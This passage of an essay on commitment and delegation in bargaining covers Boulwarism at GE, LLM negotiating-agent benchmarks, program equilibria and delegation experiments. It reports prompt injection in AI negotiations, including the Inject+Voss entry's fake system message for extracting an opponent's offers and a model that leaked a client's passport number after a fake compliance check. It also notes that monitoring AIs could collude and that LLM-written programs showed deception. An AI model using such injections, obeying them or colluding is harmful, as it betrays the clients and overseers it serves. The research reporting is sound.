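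The other side in a negotiation can sometimes widen a delegate's mandate by finding allies among the people who set it. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam argued that some people in each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, and needed the foreign pressure to get it through.

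It is hard to test whether domestic constraints help negotiators. Failed talks leave no terms to compare, so a study of signed agreements would miss the cases in which the constraints did most harm. A leader who blames the legislature may also be bluffing. Historians can check private records for what leaders thought, and *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses new archival research on one set of talks to challenge Putnam's theory. The logic of the win-set is sound, but a government can't tell from it whether a stricter legislature would bring better deals or fewer of them.

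### General Electric's firm offer

General Electric (GE) tried to bind itself in wage talks, and the resulting court case left an unusually detailed record. GE gave in to a strike in 1946 and later called the settlement a debacle. Vice president Lemuel Boulware then developed a new approach. GE found out what its workers wanted, worked out what it could afford, and made a single "fair, firm offer". It would consider facts it had overlooked, but it would not move just because a union disagreed. It advertised both the offer and its firmness to employees through letters, plant newspapers, radio and television.

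In 1960 GE used this approach on a union that represented about 70,000 of its workers. The main account is a federal appeals court ruling, the Second Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. General Electric Company* (1969). When GE showed the union its offer, union officials asked the company to delay the publicity so that GE's position wouldn't freeze before they could suggest changes. GE held back most of the publicity for only a day.

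A month later, with a strike approaching, the union proposed moving some of the money in the offer into unemployment benefits, at no extra cost to GE. The company's chief negotiator, Philip Moore, refused, saying "we would look ridiculous to change it at this late date".

The tactic won GE the negotiation. The strike began on 2 October, and on 22 October the union accepted GE's terms without seeing the full contract. But GE had committed to the details of its offer as well as the cost, so it turned down a change that might have prevented the strike at no extra cost. A mandate that limited only the total cost would have let Moore accept the change.

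The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labour law, found in 1964 that GE had failed to bargain in good faith, and the Second Circuit later upheld this finding by two votes to one. The majority held that GE could not combine a take-it-or-leave-it offer with so much publicity about its firmness that it became unable to change its position. The ruling therefore restricted the inability to back down that makes a commitment credible, but it did not forbid companies to open with their best offer or require them to make concessions.

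Judge Irving Kaufman, who wrote the main opinion, also considered an employer who tells a negotiator not to budge and then goes on a long vacation. He saw no difference between this employer and one who stays and repeats the order every day. The same reasoning would presumably cover an employer who gave the order to a program.

Judge Henry Friendly dissented on this point. Congress had said explicitly that the duty to bargain doesn't require either side to make a concession, and Friendly warned that policing bargaining styles could eventually hurt unions as much as employers. His worry is reasonable, because union officials who stir up their members before wage talks also make it hard for themselves to back down.

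The ruling depends on a duty of good faith that American law places on employers and unions. A house buyer generally has no such duty and can be as inflexible as the seller will tolerate.

### Going over the delegate's head

A narrow mandate can protect a delegate from pressure. Schelling mentions that Yale did not let instructors change recorded grades, so students had nothing to gain by threatening an instructor after a grade was recorded. But a student might still appeal to someone who could change the rule.

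B can do the same when A's delegate won't go below 60, since A would rather have 50 than nothing. Suppose B can spend c to reach A and reopen the talks, after which they split the 100 evenly. B gets 50 − c by appealing and 40 by accepting the delegate's terms, so B appeals if c is less than 10. If c is 4, A's delegate can't hold out for more than 54. The cost of reaching A protects A's position, which is why Schelling's examples include a messenger too far away to receive new instructions and a Congress that won't meet again in time.

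The law can also block the appeal. As the 1960 strike approached, GE offered the union's branch in Schenectady, New York, better terms than it had offered the national negotiators if the branch stayed at work. All three judges agreed that GE broke the law by bargaining with local branches in this way. American law makes the union's chosen representatives the only people who can bargain for its members. Under an earlier Supreme Court decision, an employer may not bypass them even if the workers approach it first.

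GE could still tell a union branch what it had offered nationally, and the judges saw nothing wrong with a letter that only did that. A ban on separate deals therefore doesn't stop a company from trying to turn members against their negotiators' position.

The other side can also get around a mandate by bringing in other issues. Union officials who have promised $2 an hour may be able to accept $1.80 plus benefits that nobody can convert into an hourly wage. Schelling pointed out that having this option weakens the original commitment. A narrow agenda can rule out that option. For example, if a country's trade negotiators have authority to discuss only cheese and cars, they can't respond to a threat about some other tariff.

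Sometimes the delegate itself asks A for a wider mandate. Schelling noted that some agents' rewards depend more on reaching a deal than on its terms. If A's delegate earns a percentage of everything A gets, settling for 54 instead of 60 costs the delegate a tenth of its pay, while failing to reach a deal costs all of it, so the delegate has good reason to ask. A delegate who earns a commission only on the amount above 60 would get nothing from a deal at 54 and has no reason to ask.

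## AI negotiators and instructions not to concede

A language model earns no commission, so it has no pay to protect by settling for 54 instead of 60. Its owner can also use one line of text to forbid it to go below 60. Both features seem to suit it to refusing concessions, but it may also be easy to persuade or trick. An owner also needs to know whether refusing to concede leads to better deals, and how often it leads to no deal.

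### Keeping to the limit

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain over a single price in a test called TERMS-Bench. The other side was a simulator with a hidden limit that it never broke. In a third of each model's 1,800 negotiations, no price suited both sides, so the model could make a deal only by breaking its own limit. Twelve models never did this, and the other did it once in 600 of these negotiations.

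Older and weaker models follow instructions less reliably. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained in pairs over supply contracts. Each contract set a quantity and a total payment, so an agent had to do some arithmetic to spot a loss. Both sides had instructions to reject contracts that would lose them money. The weakest models still agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and 0.0% for the best ones.

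Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models on the SovereignNegotiation-Bench benchmark. The models represented consumers in disputes such as those over refunds and medical bills. Fifteen accepted less than the client's limit in 6% of cases or fewer, and the worst, a very small model, did so in 26%. The models did worse when the client raised the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements they reached after such a change met only the old limit.

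A good model will therefore usually obey a fixed limit, at least in tests like these.

### Giving the limit away

An agent can keep to its limit and still reveal it to the other side. In Liu's tests, 16 of the 17 models revealed the limit more often than they broke it, and disclosure rates ranged from 2% to 80%. In one dispute with an internet provider, a model asked for a $165 credit but said the client would complain to the regulator if she got less than $145, and the provider paid $145.

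To measure the loss this causes, Liu wrote a simple program that shares useful evidence, never mentions the limit, and appeals to a higher level when the other side claims to have made its final offer. It got the right outcome without breaching the client's limit, authority or confidences in 92% of cases, while the language models did so in 6% to 75%. On average, it captured 70% of the gain a well-behaved agent could have made. When Liu added one sentence revealing the limit, the gain fell to zero, because the simulated opponent then offered exactly the limit and refused to move.

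That opponent is deliberately harsh, and Liu notes that today's models often fail to exploit a limit they have learned. The tests also left out the strongest commercial models, but those can leak too. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed a renter's budget while negotiating a lease. They measured leakage by asking another model that had not seen the client's private facts to reconstruct them from the agent's reply. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 37%, where 100% would mean the other side could recover everything. Training small models against an opponent of this kind reduced leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points, so owners may be able to fix much of the problem.

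Schelling's house buyer wants the seller to know the $16,000 limit but not the $20,000 valuation. If the buyer's agent knows both numbers, it may reveal the valuation, and the seller will then treat the limit as a bluff. The buyer can prevent this by telling the agent only the limit.

Disclosure hurt clients so much in Liu's tests because the limit was their real minimum. If the client in the internet dispute had told the agent that she needed at least $165, the same slip would have brought an offer of $165 under the benchmark's rules, provided the company could go that high. If it could not, she would have lost a deal she wanted. An owner who wants a commitment should choose the limit carefully and not tell the agent about any lower offer they would accept.

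### Talking the agent down

The limit is only the minimum the agent may accept. If the owner sets a limit of 50 and tells the agent to aim for 60, the other side can still bargain it down toward 50.

Zhang and colleagues found that wording alone affects how much a model concedes. Their simulator chose its prices first, and a separate model then put them into words, so the messages never changed the offers. Yet all 13 models did worse when the simulator's messages gave real clues to its attitude than when the messages were muted. Friendly messages led them to concede too much, and pressure made their behaviour brittle. They lost between about 1% and 6% of the gap between the two sides' limits. Claude Opus 4.6, which earned the most overall, had one of the two largest losses.

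In Liu's tests, instructions hidden in the other side's messages measurably affected the models' success, while false deadlines and invented company policies did not. Models obeyed hidden instructions in 5% to 57% of the cases in which they received one. For example, one model handed over its client's passport number and home address after receiving a fake "compliance check" that required them.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) reports a similar trick in a competition between AI negotiators. One entry, Inject+Voss, sent the other agent a message that looked like a system instruction and asked it to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one. The message said that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. If the other agent later proposed anything worse than it had revealed, Inject+Voss replied, "how am I supposed to do that?" Inject+Voss was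 among the best entries at winning value for itself.

A negotiating agent that gives way only rarely may still not be committed enough, because the other side can test it by sending one more message. In the bridge example, B yields if the chance that A's program will hold its course is above 1/3, but B can test that program only by risking a crash.

Suppose A's delegate demands 60 out of 100, and each attempt to talk it down to 50 has a 1% chance of success. B can still accept the remaining 40 if an attempt fails, so B may as well try. If B's software makes 100 independent attempts, it succeeds 63% of the time and A's average share falls to about 53.7. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because if one argument fails, similar ones may too. But B can vary the arguments, and can practise on a copy of the model if it is publicly available. A would do better to cap the number of messages.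 If B gets only ten attempts, it succeeds less than 10% of the time and A averages about 59.

### Firmness and failed deals

Capable models bargaining in their usual way nearly always reach a deal if one is possible. Liang and Xu's agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations. In TERMS-Bench, every model except GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker one, closed more than 93% of the possible deals. Owners usually want this, but it makes a model's threat to walk away less believable. A rival who knows that the model almost always makes a deal when one is possible can expect it to concede as far as its limit if it has to.

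The competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues gives some idea of what happens when owners tell their agents to be tough. Participants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the agents met in over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). The researchers scored the instructions for warmth and dominance. Dominant agents gained more from the deals they reached. Warm agents gained less from each deal but reached more of them, and in negotiations with several issues they gained more overall.

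An agent called The Art of the Deal had orders to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to win much. Therapist 2.0 had orders to build rapport and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal, and it did well.

These results are weak evidence against commitment, because the agents couldn't see each other's instructions. An agent facing The Art of the Deal met a rude opponent but had no proof that the opponent was unable to concede, as if A had installed the stubborn program in secret. The researchers also didn't assign the instructions at random, so the tough instructions may have differed from the others in more than toughness. Some deals may also have failed because of GPT-4o-mini itself, which closed only 52% of the possible deals in TERMS-Bench.

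Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less if the other side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating anyway. A demand for 60 is also most likely to succeed in that situation.

Simple programs that concede little or nothing have done badly in the benchmarks. One of Zhang and colleagues' programs gave up only 1% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. It reached 92% of the possible deals but captured only 27% of the gap between the two sides' limits, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. In Liu's benchmark, when a program never conceded, the other side walked away in 97% of cases.

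However, Liu's simulated opponent walks away only after repeated demands far beyond what it could accept. The program failed because it asked for too much, just as Schelling's buyer would fail if he insisted on a price below the seller's minimum. Neither simulator can read the program's code, so neither can give in because the code shows that waiting is pointless.

A negotiator can do well even when its offers are often rejected. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared language models, 216 people and custom-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The statistical agents earned the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. The language models were more conservative.

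### When the other side can see the firmness

Liang and Xu come closest to testing visible firmness. Their instructions gave each agent a discount factor, the share of a deal's value that remains if agreement takes one more round, and both agents knew both factors. An agent with a factor of 0.9 loses 10% a round, so it can hold out more easily than an agent with a factor of 0.4, which loses 60%.

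When the best models from different companies bargained, buyers got 81% of the gains from trade when they were more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9 against the seller's 0.4. They got 46% when the factors were reversed. Bargaining theory predicts 91% and 13%. Patience increased the buyers' share, but the splits were more even than predicted, so an owner who relied on the theory would expect too much from a patient agent.

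An owner can give the agent a discount factor that differs from the owner's true one. Liang and Xu tested whether owners gain by exaggerating their patience, keeping the other side's factor at 0.9. When the owner's true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did better as sellers if told to use 0.9. Only three did better as buyers with 0.9, and two did best as buyers with 0.4. Even when the owner's true factor was 0.9, five of the nine did better as buyers when they were made less patient than the owner.

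Visible patience helped most sellers but did not reliably help buyers. The experiment changed only one side's instructions at a time, so it doesn't show what happens when both owners exaggerate. Because a patient agent can still concede, patience is a weaker commitment than a fixed limit.

Choosing a model is another way to choose how a delegate tends to bargain. As a seller facing other companies' best models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the gains, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%. A rival who knows which model it faces can use this information, even without seeing the instructions.

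The rival might also learn something from knowing who wrote the agent's instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used car. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere, and the buyer could find a similar car for $22,000. Everyone's goal was to capture as much of the $4,000 difference as possible. The results clustered at an even split and at zero, which is what each side got if the negotiation failed.

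The personal traits of the people who wrote the agents' instructions, including personality and gender, explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, even though the agents had no information about these traits. The text of the instructions explained 63%. A rival who knows the writer therefore has some clue to how the agent will bargain, but a much weaker one than the instructions would give.

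The experiment provides little evidence about rigid mandates. Participants saw examples of good and bad instructions before they wrote their own, and notes from a talk on *Agentic Interactions* list fixed minimum and maximum prices as a sign of bad instructions.

### Putting a fixed rule around the model

A simple program that rejects any offer below 60 can commit its owner better than a capable model can. The program is easier to verify, it doesn't respond to flattery or to good arguments for 55, and it can't reveal a lower limit because it doesn't contain one.

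The program's weakness is that it can't explore trades. If the other side offers 58 plus something else worth 5 to the owner, a program that counts only the 58 will reject the offer.

The owner can let the model negotiate while a program blocks any agreement below the limit. Liu tried this with one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The program stopped nearly all unauthorized agreements, but it didn't reduce leaks because it didn't read the messages. Changing the model's instructions to make it more guarded reduced breaches but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in agreement from 59% to 26%.

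The other side must know that the blocking program exists. Otherwise it will keep trying to persuade a model that has no power to agree, and may give up before making an acceptable offer.

### What companies use negotiating agents for

Companies already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. Vaccaro and colleagues describe how Walmart began using a system from Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one. MIT Sloan also names Maersk and Vodafone as users of such agents. According to Liang and Xu, systems such as Pactum's and Arkestro's give the agent contract terms, permitted ranges and fallback rules, which amount to a mandate.

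These accounts attribute the systems' appeal to their scale and lower costs. None describes a company that bought a negotiating agent because the agent would refuse to concede. There is at least some commercial interest in beating other agents, though. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the creator of Inject+Voss worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

A company that buys an AI negotiator to save money might commit itself to a maximum price by accident. If a small supplier can't reach a human buyer, the top of the agent's permitted range is as fixed for that supplier as a $16,000 limit set by a board. The commitment is weaker against a large supplier, which can call the head of purchasing.

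## Delegates that make cooperation credible

Apart from central banks, most of the delegates discussed so far have made threats or held out for a better price. A delegate can also make a promise believable, which can benefit both sides.

In the quantity game, two owners who paid their managers partly for revenue earned 512 each, down from 711. If the firms split a monopolist's output instead, each would make 20 units, sell them at 60 and earn 800. A simple agreement to do this wouldn't hold, because either firm could earn 900 by making 30 units while the other still made 20.

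A different public contract removes the temptation. Suppose each owner pays the manager only for making 20 units plus two more for every unit the rival makes above 20. If both managers have this contract, the only outputs that satisfy both contracts are 20 each. If the second owner instead hires a manager who will make 30, the first manager sees that contract and makes 40. The price falls to 30 and the second firm earns 300. No other contract would earn the second owner more than the 800 it gets when both firms make 20, so neither owner has a reason to switch.

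Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved a much more general result in *Observable Contracts*. They showed that any Pareto-optimal outcome, where no player can do better without another doing worse, can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium of a game played through delegates. In such an equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response at every stage, so nobody relies on an empty threat.

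The result requires the contracts to be common knowledge. If the second owner's contract were secret, the first manager would keep making 20 units and the second firm could earn its profit of 900. Renegotiation does less harm if it ends before the contracts become public. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* finds that owners in a quantity game can then still reach the highest joint profit.

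The owners also have to adopt the right contracts together. In the example, if each expects the other to use the old revenue-based contract, neither can gain by changing alone, and both keep earning 512. The cooperative outcome is also efficient only for the firms. Their customers pay 60 instead of 36, so from outside this kind of cooperation looks like a cartel.

### Promises that depend on the other side's promise

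The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why a promise often needs a condition. A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A hands the choice to a delegate that always cooperates, A's promise is credible, but a selfish B will defect and get a payoff of 5. A therefore needs a delegate that cooperates only if B has made a similar commitment.

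*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a divorcing couple who can each hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If the settlement has the payoffs above and the lawyers know each other's type, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does. If both spouses hire one, they get 3 each.

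Conditional promises can fail when they are circular. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. They solve this by making each commitment respond to the other side's commitment, not to its final action. If each shop promises to undercut the competitor's *advertised* price, both sell at $450.

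They proved that in any two-player game where both sides know the payoffs, commitments of this kind can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what that player could secure against a hostile opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that minimum is a payoff of 1. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can choose to play without committing.

### Programs that read each other

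A computer program can check another program's commitment by reading its code. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program that receives the other's text before acting. One such program cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one does, it defects and the other player gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching to a different program.

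This would also help the drivers at the bridge. If each installs a program that yields only to an identical program, both yield and get 3, instead of crashing as two programs that never yield would. A driver who installs anything else faces a program that won't yield, and gets at most 2.

The weakness is that the programs must be identical. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that someone from a different community might write a slightly different version of the program. The two versions would defect on each other, even though both programmers wanted to cooperate.

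One alternative is for each program to look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that do this. They can cooperate without having matching code, and they never cooperate with a program that defects. But proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible.

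Running the other program is easier. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulated copies cooperates outright, which takes 20 steps on average. Every program above that copy in the chain then cooperates too. Against this program, one that always defects gets 5 in 5% of cases and 1 otherwise, or 1.2 on average, so it would do better to cooperate.

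With three or more players, this method can run forever, because each program has to simulate at least two others, which each simulate at least two more. Cooper and colleagues fixed this by having each program draw a random number of rounds, then simulate all the players in an imaginary repeated game of that length. This also lets the program identify who defected first. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can support any feasible outcome that gives every player more than the secure minimum.

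Some cooperation is impossible without shared random numbers. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects at random three-quarters of the time can average more than 10.6, because the other two pirates' programs can't coordinate their punishment.

*Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (Wärneryd, 2014) shows that, even without seeing a rival's code, it can be enough for a player to know which broad class the rival's rule belongs to, as long as that class reveals how the rival would treat a cooperator. This is encouraging for AI agents, whose exact instructions are hard to inspect.

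Transparency can also make unwanted cooperation easier. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) found that programs in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments sustain more cooperation when they have more information about each other. The paper warns that AI systems that are supposed to check one another could use the same information to collude. Readable code does not guarantee good faith either. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for similar games in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, deceptive strategies emerged alongside cooperative ones.

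### Making a clash cheaper

These results leave a bargaining problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides know they would otherwise get 1 each, so 3 each is better. In Chicken, each driver may expect the other to yield, and a driver who expects to get 4 won't agree to 3.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that leave no principal worse off, however the delegates would have played. In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. By default, both countries raise armies because an armed country could invade an unarmed one. If both demand the desert, they go to war.

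Suppose the countries agree to send their leaders without armies. If both leaders demand the desert, nothing terrible happens. But each country tells its commission to treat that outcome as if it were as bad as war, perhaps by tying the commission's pay to the numbers in the third column.

| Who demands the desert | Countries' payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions act on | Countries' payoffs without armies |
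|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The countries get what they would have got, except that a war worth −3 to each becomes a harmless dispute worth 1. If each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetrical equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. Neither country needs to know that probability to see that it can't end up worse off.

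The false value of −3 is essential. If the commissions knew that a clash was harmless, both would always demand the desert and each country would get 1. A country that had expected its rival to back down would be worse off, so it would refuse to disarm.

The argument assumes that delegates play games the same way if they differ only in their labels, and that they ignore any option that is always worse than another. Both assumptions are reasonable for programs that respond only to payoffs, but less so for people, who may find it hard to fear a harmless dispute as much as a war. Each country's instructions must also apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed rival and get 5, leaving the rival with −5.

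*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the idea with side payments and outside investors. The method would work at the bridge if the payoffs were money. Both drivers really yield, which gives them 3 each, while their delegates play Chicken on paper. If only one delegate yields on paper, its driver pays the other driver 1, so they end with 2 and 4 as usual. If neither delegate yields, each driver pays 3 to an investor and ends with 0, as in a crash. That happens one time in nine under random play, so the right to receive the combined payment of 6 is worth about 0.67. The drivers sell this right in advance and split the proceeds, which raises each driver's average from 2.67 to 3.

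When several safe improvements favour different sides, the principals have to bargain over which to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tends to make this harder. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, also notes in a research agenda that a party might make bigger demands once it expects a clash to do little damage. Its rival would then have reason to reject the arrangement. The group suggests that each party may have to show that its demands are the same as they would have been if the rival had refused to take part.

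### An AI that cannot defect

The programs in Tennenholtz's model cooperate only with programs that meet a condition. Ao and Wu study a simpler AI that always cooperates, and ask who would want to use it.

In Ao and Wu's model, randomly matched strangers play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs in the table above. Selfish people care only about those payoffs. Conditional cooperators get a bonus of 3 if both sides cooperate, which makes that outcome worth 6 to them. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is.

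Without AI, cooperation depends on x, the share of conditional cooperators. If they all cooperate, each expects 6x from cooperating and 5x + (1 − x) from defecting, so cooperating is worthwhile only if x is at least 1/2. Below that, everyone defects and gets 1, including people who would have liked to cooperate.

Suppose each person chooses between an AI that can only cooperate and one that can also defect, and the other side sees the choice. A conditional cooperator who meets the constrained AI will cooperate, because they get 6 from mutual cooperation and only 5 from defecting. A selfish person will defect and get 5. The first conditional cooperator to adopt the constrained AI therefore expects 6x, where x is the probability that the other person is a conditional cooperator. This is more than the 1 they would get from mutual defection if x is above 1/6.

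The threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/6 because defecting is less tempting. Without AI, a defector gets 5 from every partner who cooperates. With the constrained AI, partners cooperate because they can see the constraint, so a user who gave it up would lose that cooperation and get 1.

Suppose 40% of the population are conditional cooperators. In equilibrium, 70% of these cooperators adopt the constrained AI. The other 30% don't need to, because when two conditional cooperators meet, one constrained AI is enough for both to cooperate. Excluding the bonus, users of the constrained AI earn 1.2 on average, the other conditional cooperators earn 1.56, and selfish people earn 2.12. Everyone earned 1 before, so all three groups gain, and selfish people gain the most.

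Ao and Wu then assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. As conditional cooperators become rarer, a user of the constrained AI meets more people who exploit it and fewer who respond well. When conditional cooperators' share of the population falls to 25%, only 40% of them still use the AI. As their share approaches 1/6, adoption disappears and everyone defects again. Without the AI, their share would have stayed at 40%, because both types would have earned the same.

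This long-run prediction is more speculative than the lower threshold, because people may keep their values even when selfish neighbours earn more, and they don't usually deal with randomly chosen strangers. But a company might drop a constrained AI much sooner than people would change their values, if it kept losing money to competitors who exploited the AI.

Imperfect visibility weakens both effects. If the other side notices the constraint only half the time, the user is bound in every encounter but benefits in only half of them. The threshold for adoption rises from 1/6 to 1/3. Fewer populations can use the AI to start cooperating, but the decline also stops earlier, leaving a third of the population as conditional cooperators.

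Letting users occasionally bypass the AI, which can make it more attractive to them, has the opposite effect. If they regain the freedom to defect 20% of the time, the threshold falls to 1/7, so people keep using the AI for longer and the share of conditional cooperators falls further.

The right to refuse a match can stop the decline altogether. Suppose people see each other's AI before deciding whether to play, and each gets a payoff between 0 and 3 if either refuses. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish people, uses the constrained AI and refuses to play with anyone who doesn't. They all earn 3, and a selfish person who switched to an unconstrained AI would have no one to exploit. The option to refuse makes an unconditional promise work much like Tennenholtz's conditional one, without anyone having to read code.

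Ao and Wu also find equilibria in which selfish people still earn more. If the payoff from a refused match is 0.5, these can occur even when only a twelfth of the population are conditional cooperators. If the payoff is 2, they can occur at any share above a third. Being able to refuse a match protects cooperators only if they expect enough other people to insist on the constrained AI too.

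## Laboratory experiments on delegating to people and programs

People who act through a delegate often get different results from people who act for themselves, and commitment is only one possible reason. Suppose a proposer has 20 lottery tickets and offers some of them to a responder, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Before seeing the offer, the responder programs an agent to refuse anything below 8. If the proposer would have offered 3 but offers 8 after seeing the program, the program has worked as a commitment.

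The responder's program can also affect the outcome when the proposer knows nothing about it. A responder who would have taken 3 tickets in the moment may decide, after calmly thinking through every possible offer in advance, that 3 out of 20 is too unfair to accept. Delegation can also make people feel less morally responsible for the result, so a proposer who would be embarrassed to offer 3 tickets in person might let a program do it.

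Commitment is the only effect of delegation that requires the opponent to know about the delegate. To isolate it, an experiment could have all participants fix their choices in advance and then reveal those choices to only some opponents. Most experiments with programs don't do this.

### Bargaining and selling through other people

Fershtman and Gneezy's ultimatum experiment came close to this test with human delegates. Delegates reduced the responders' share when their contracts were hidden but increased it when their contracts were visible. Cooler judgment or moral distance should have affected both versions about equally, so the difference is good evidence of commitment.

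Firm owners seem to find it harder to profit from visible delegates. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2004), Huck, Müller and Normann had participants play the owners and managers of two firms that set quantities. Each owner chose between a contract that based the manager's pay on profit and one that added a bonus for sales. Managers knew both contracts before choosing their output, so the experiment could test strategic delegation. Theory predicts that both owners will choose the sales bonus, but owners rarely chose it.

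The owners had a good reason to avoid the sales bonus. When only one manager had one, the two managers did not produce the quantities that theory predicts, so the bonus was not profitable. In the earlier quantity game, an owner whose manager ignores costs gains only if the rival makes more than two thirds of the predicted cut in output. A manager who would rather lose some money than yield to an aggressive competitor might not cut output that much. This may be one reason most of the firms in Bloomfield's data had no revenue-based pay, even after rivals could see such pay.

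Delegates may also make it harder to reach a deal. Schotter et al. (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, ask why face-to-face bargaining is extremely efficient in the laboratory but often breaks down outside it. Their explanation is that real-world bargainers are usually agents for somebody else. If so, experiments in which people bargain for themselves understate how often talks fail when both sides send delegates. For example, if A and B are dividing 100 and each sends a delegate who can't accept less than 60, no deal is possible.

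### Programs in a collective-risk game

Several of the experiments with programmed delegates are about cooperation within a group. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) put participants, mostly students, in groups of six and gave each person 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, every player contributed 0, 2 or 4 units to a common account. If the account reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left; otherwise, there was a 90% chance that they all lost it.

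If all six players give 2 units a round, they reach the target and keep 20 each. If nobody gives anything, each has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 on average. But a player does best by giving nothing while the others reach the target.

Some groups played this game directly. In others, each player picked one of five ready-made programs, such as one that always gave 2 or one that gave only if the others had recently given enough. In a third set of groups, the players programmed their own agents by choosing how much to give after high, medium and low contributions from the others. Players could not change a program once the game had begun.

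The table shows how many groups reached the target. The second row comes from a later experiment with smaller groups and a lower risk.

| | Played directly | Played through programs |
|---|---|---|
| Six players, 90% risk | 8 of 12 groups | 20 of 23 groups |
| Four players, 50% risk, first game | 37 of 44 groups | 42 of 71 groups |

The rise from 67% to 87% in the first row is encouraging, but it is based on few groups. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear by chance about one time in six. The groups that played directly also came from an earlier experiment, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

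Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that the programs work as commitment devices by holding people to their original plan. Many people who played directly began by giving 2 units and later changed course. A program follows the plan without being swayed by temptation or by a sense of betrayal when somebody else gives nothing.

But this is a commitment against oneself, like giving a friend the car keys before a party. Players couldn't influence one another by committing, because they all chose their programs before the first round without seeing anyone else's. They could watch the contributions during the game but couldn't respond. An early version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), suggested that telling players which programs the others had chosen might raise success further, as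 pledges can.

In another part of the experiment, people could respond to programs. Three people played alongside three programs taken from groups that had succeeded. The people knew that their group included programs, but not which members were programs. These mixed groups reached the target in 11 of 16 games, about as often as all-human groups. In the groups that failed, 80% of the people thought that the humans had given more, although the programs had given very slightly more. These people didn't recognise the programs' steady contributions, so they couldn't be reassured by them.

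### Reprogramming after a failure

The second row of the table comes from *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), which reports a similar game played online by 460 people in groups of four. The target was 80, and a group that missed it had a 50% chance of losing everything. At that risk, a group in which nobody gives anything does as well on average as one in which everybody gives a fair share. This time, the groups with programs succeeded less often.

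The gap in success rates was widest when players could give any whole number from 0 to 4. In that case, about 91% of the groups that played directly reached the target, compared with roughly half of the groups with programs. When players could give only 0, 2 or 4, success rates didn't differ significantly, even though the groups with programs gave more money.

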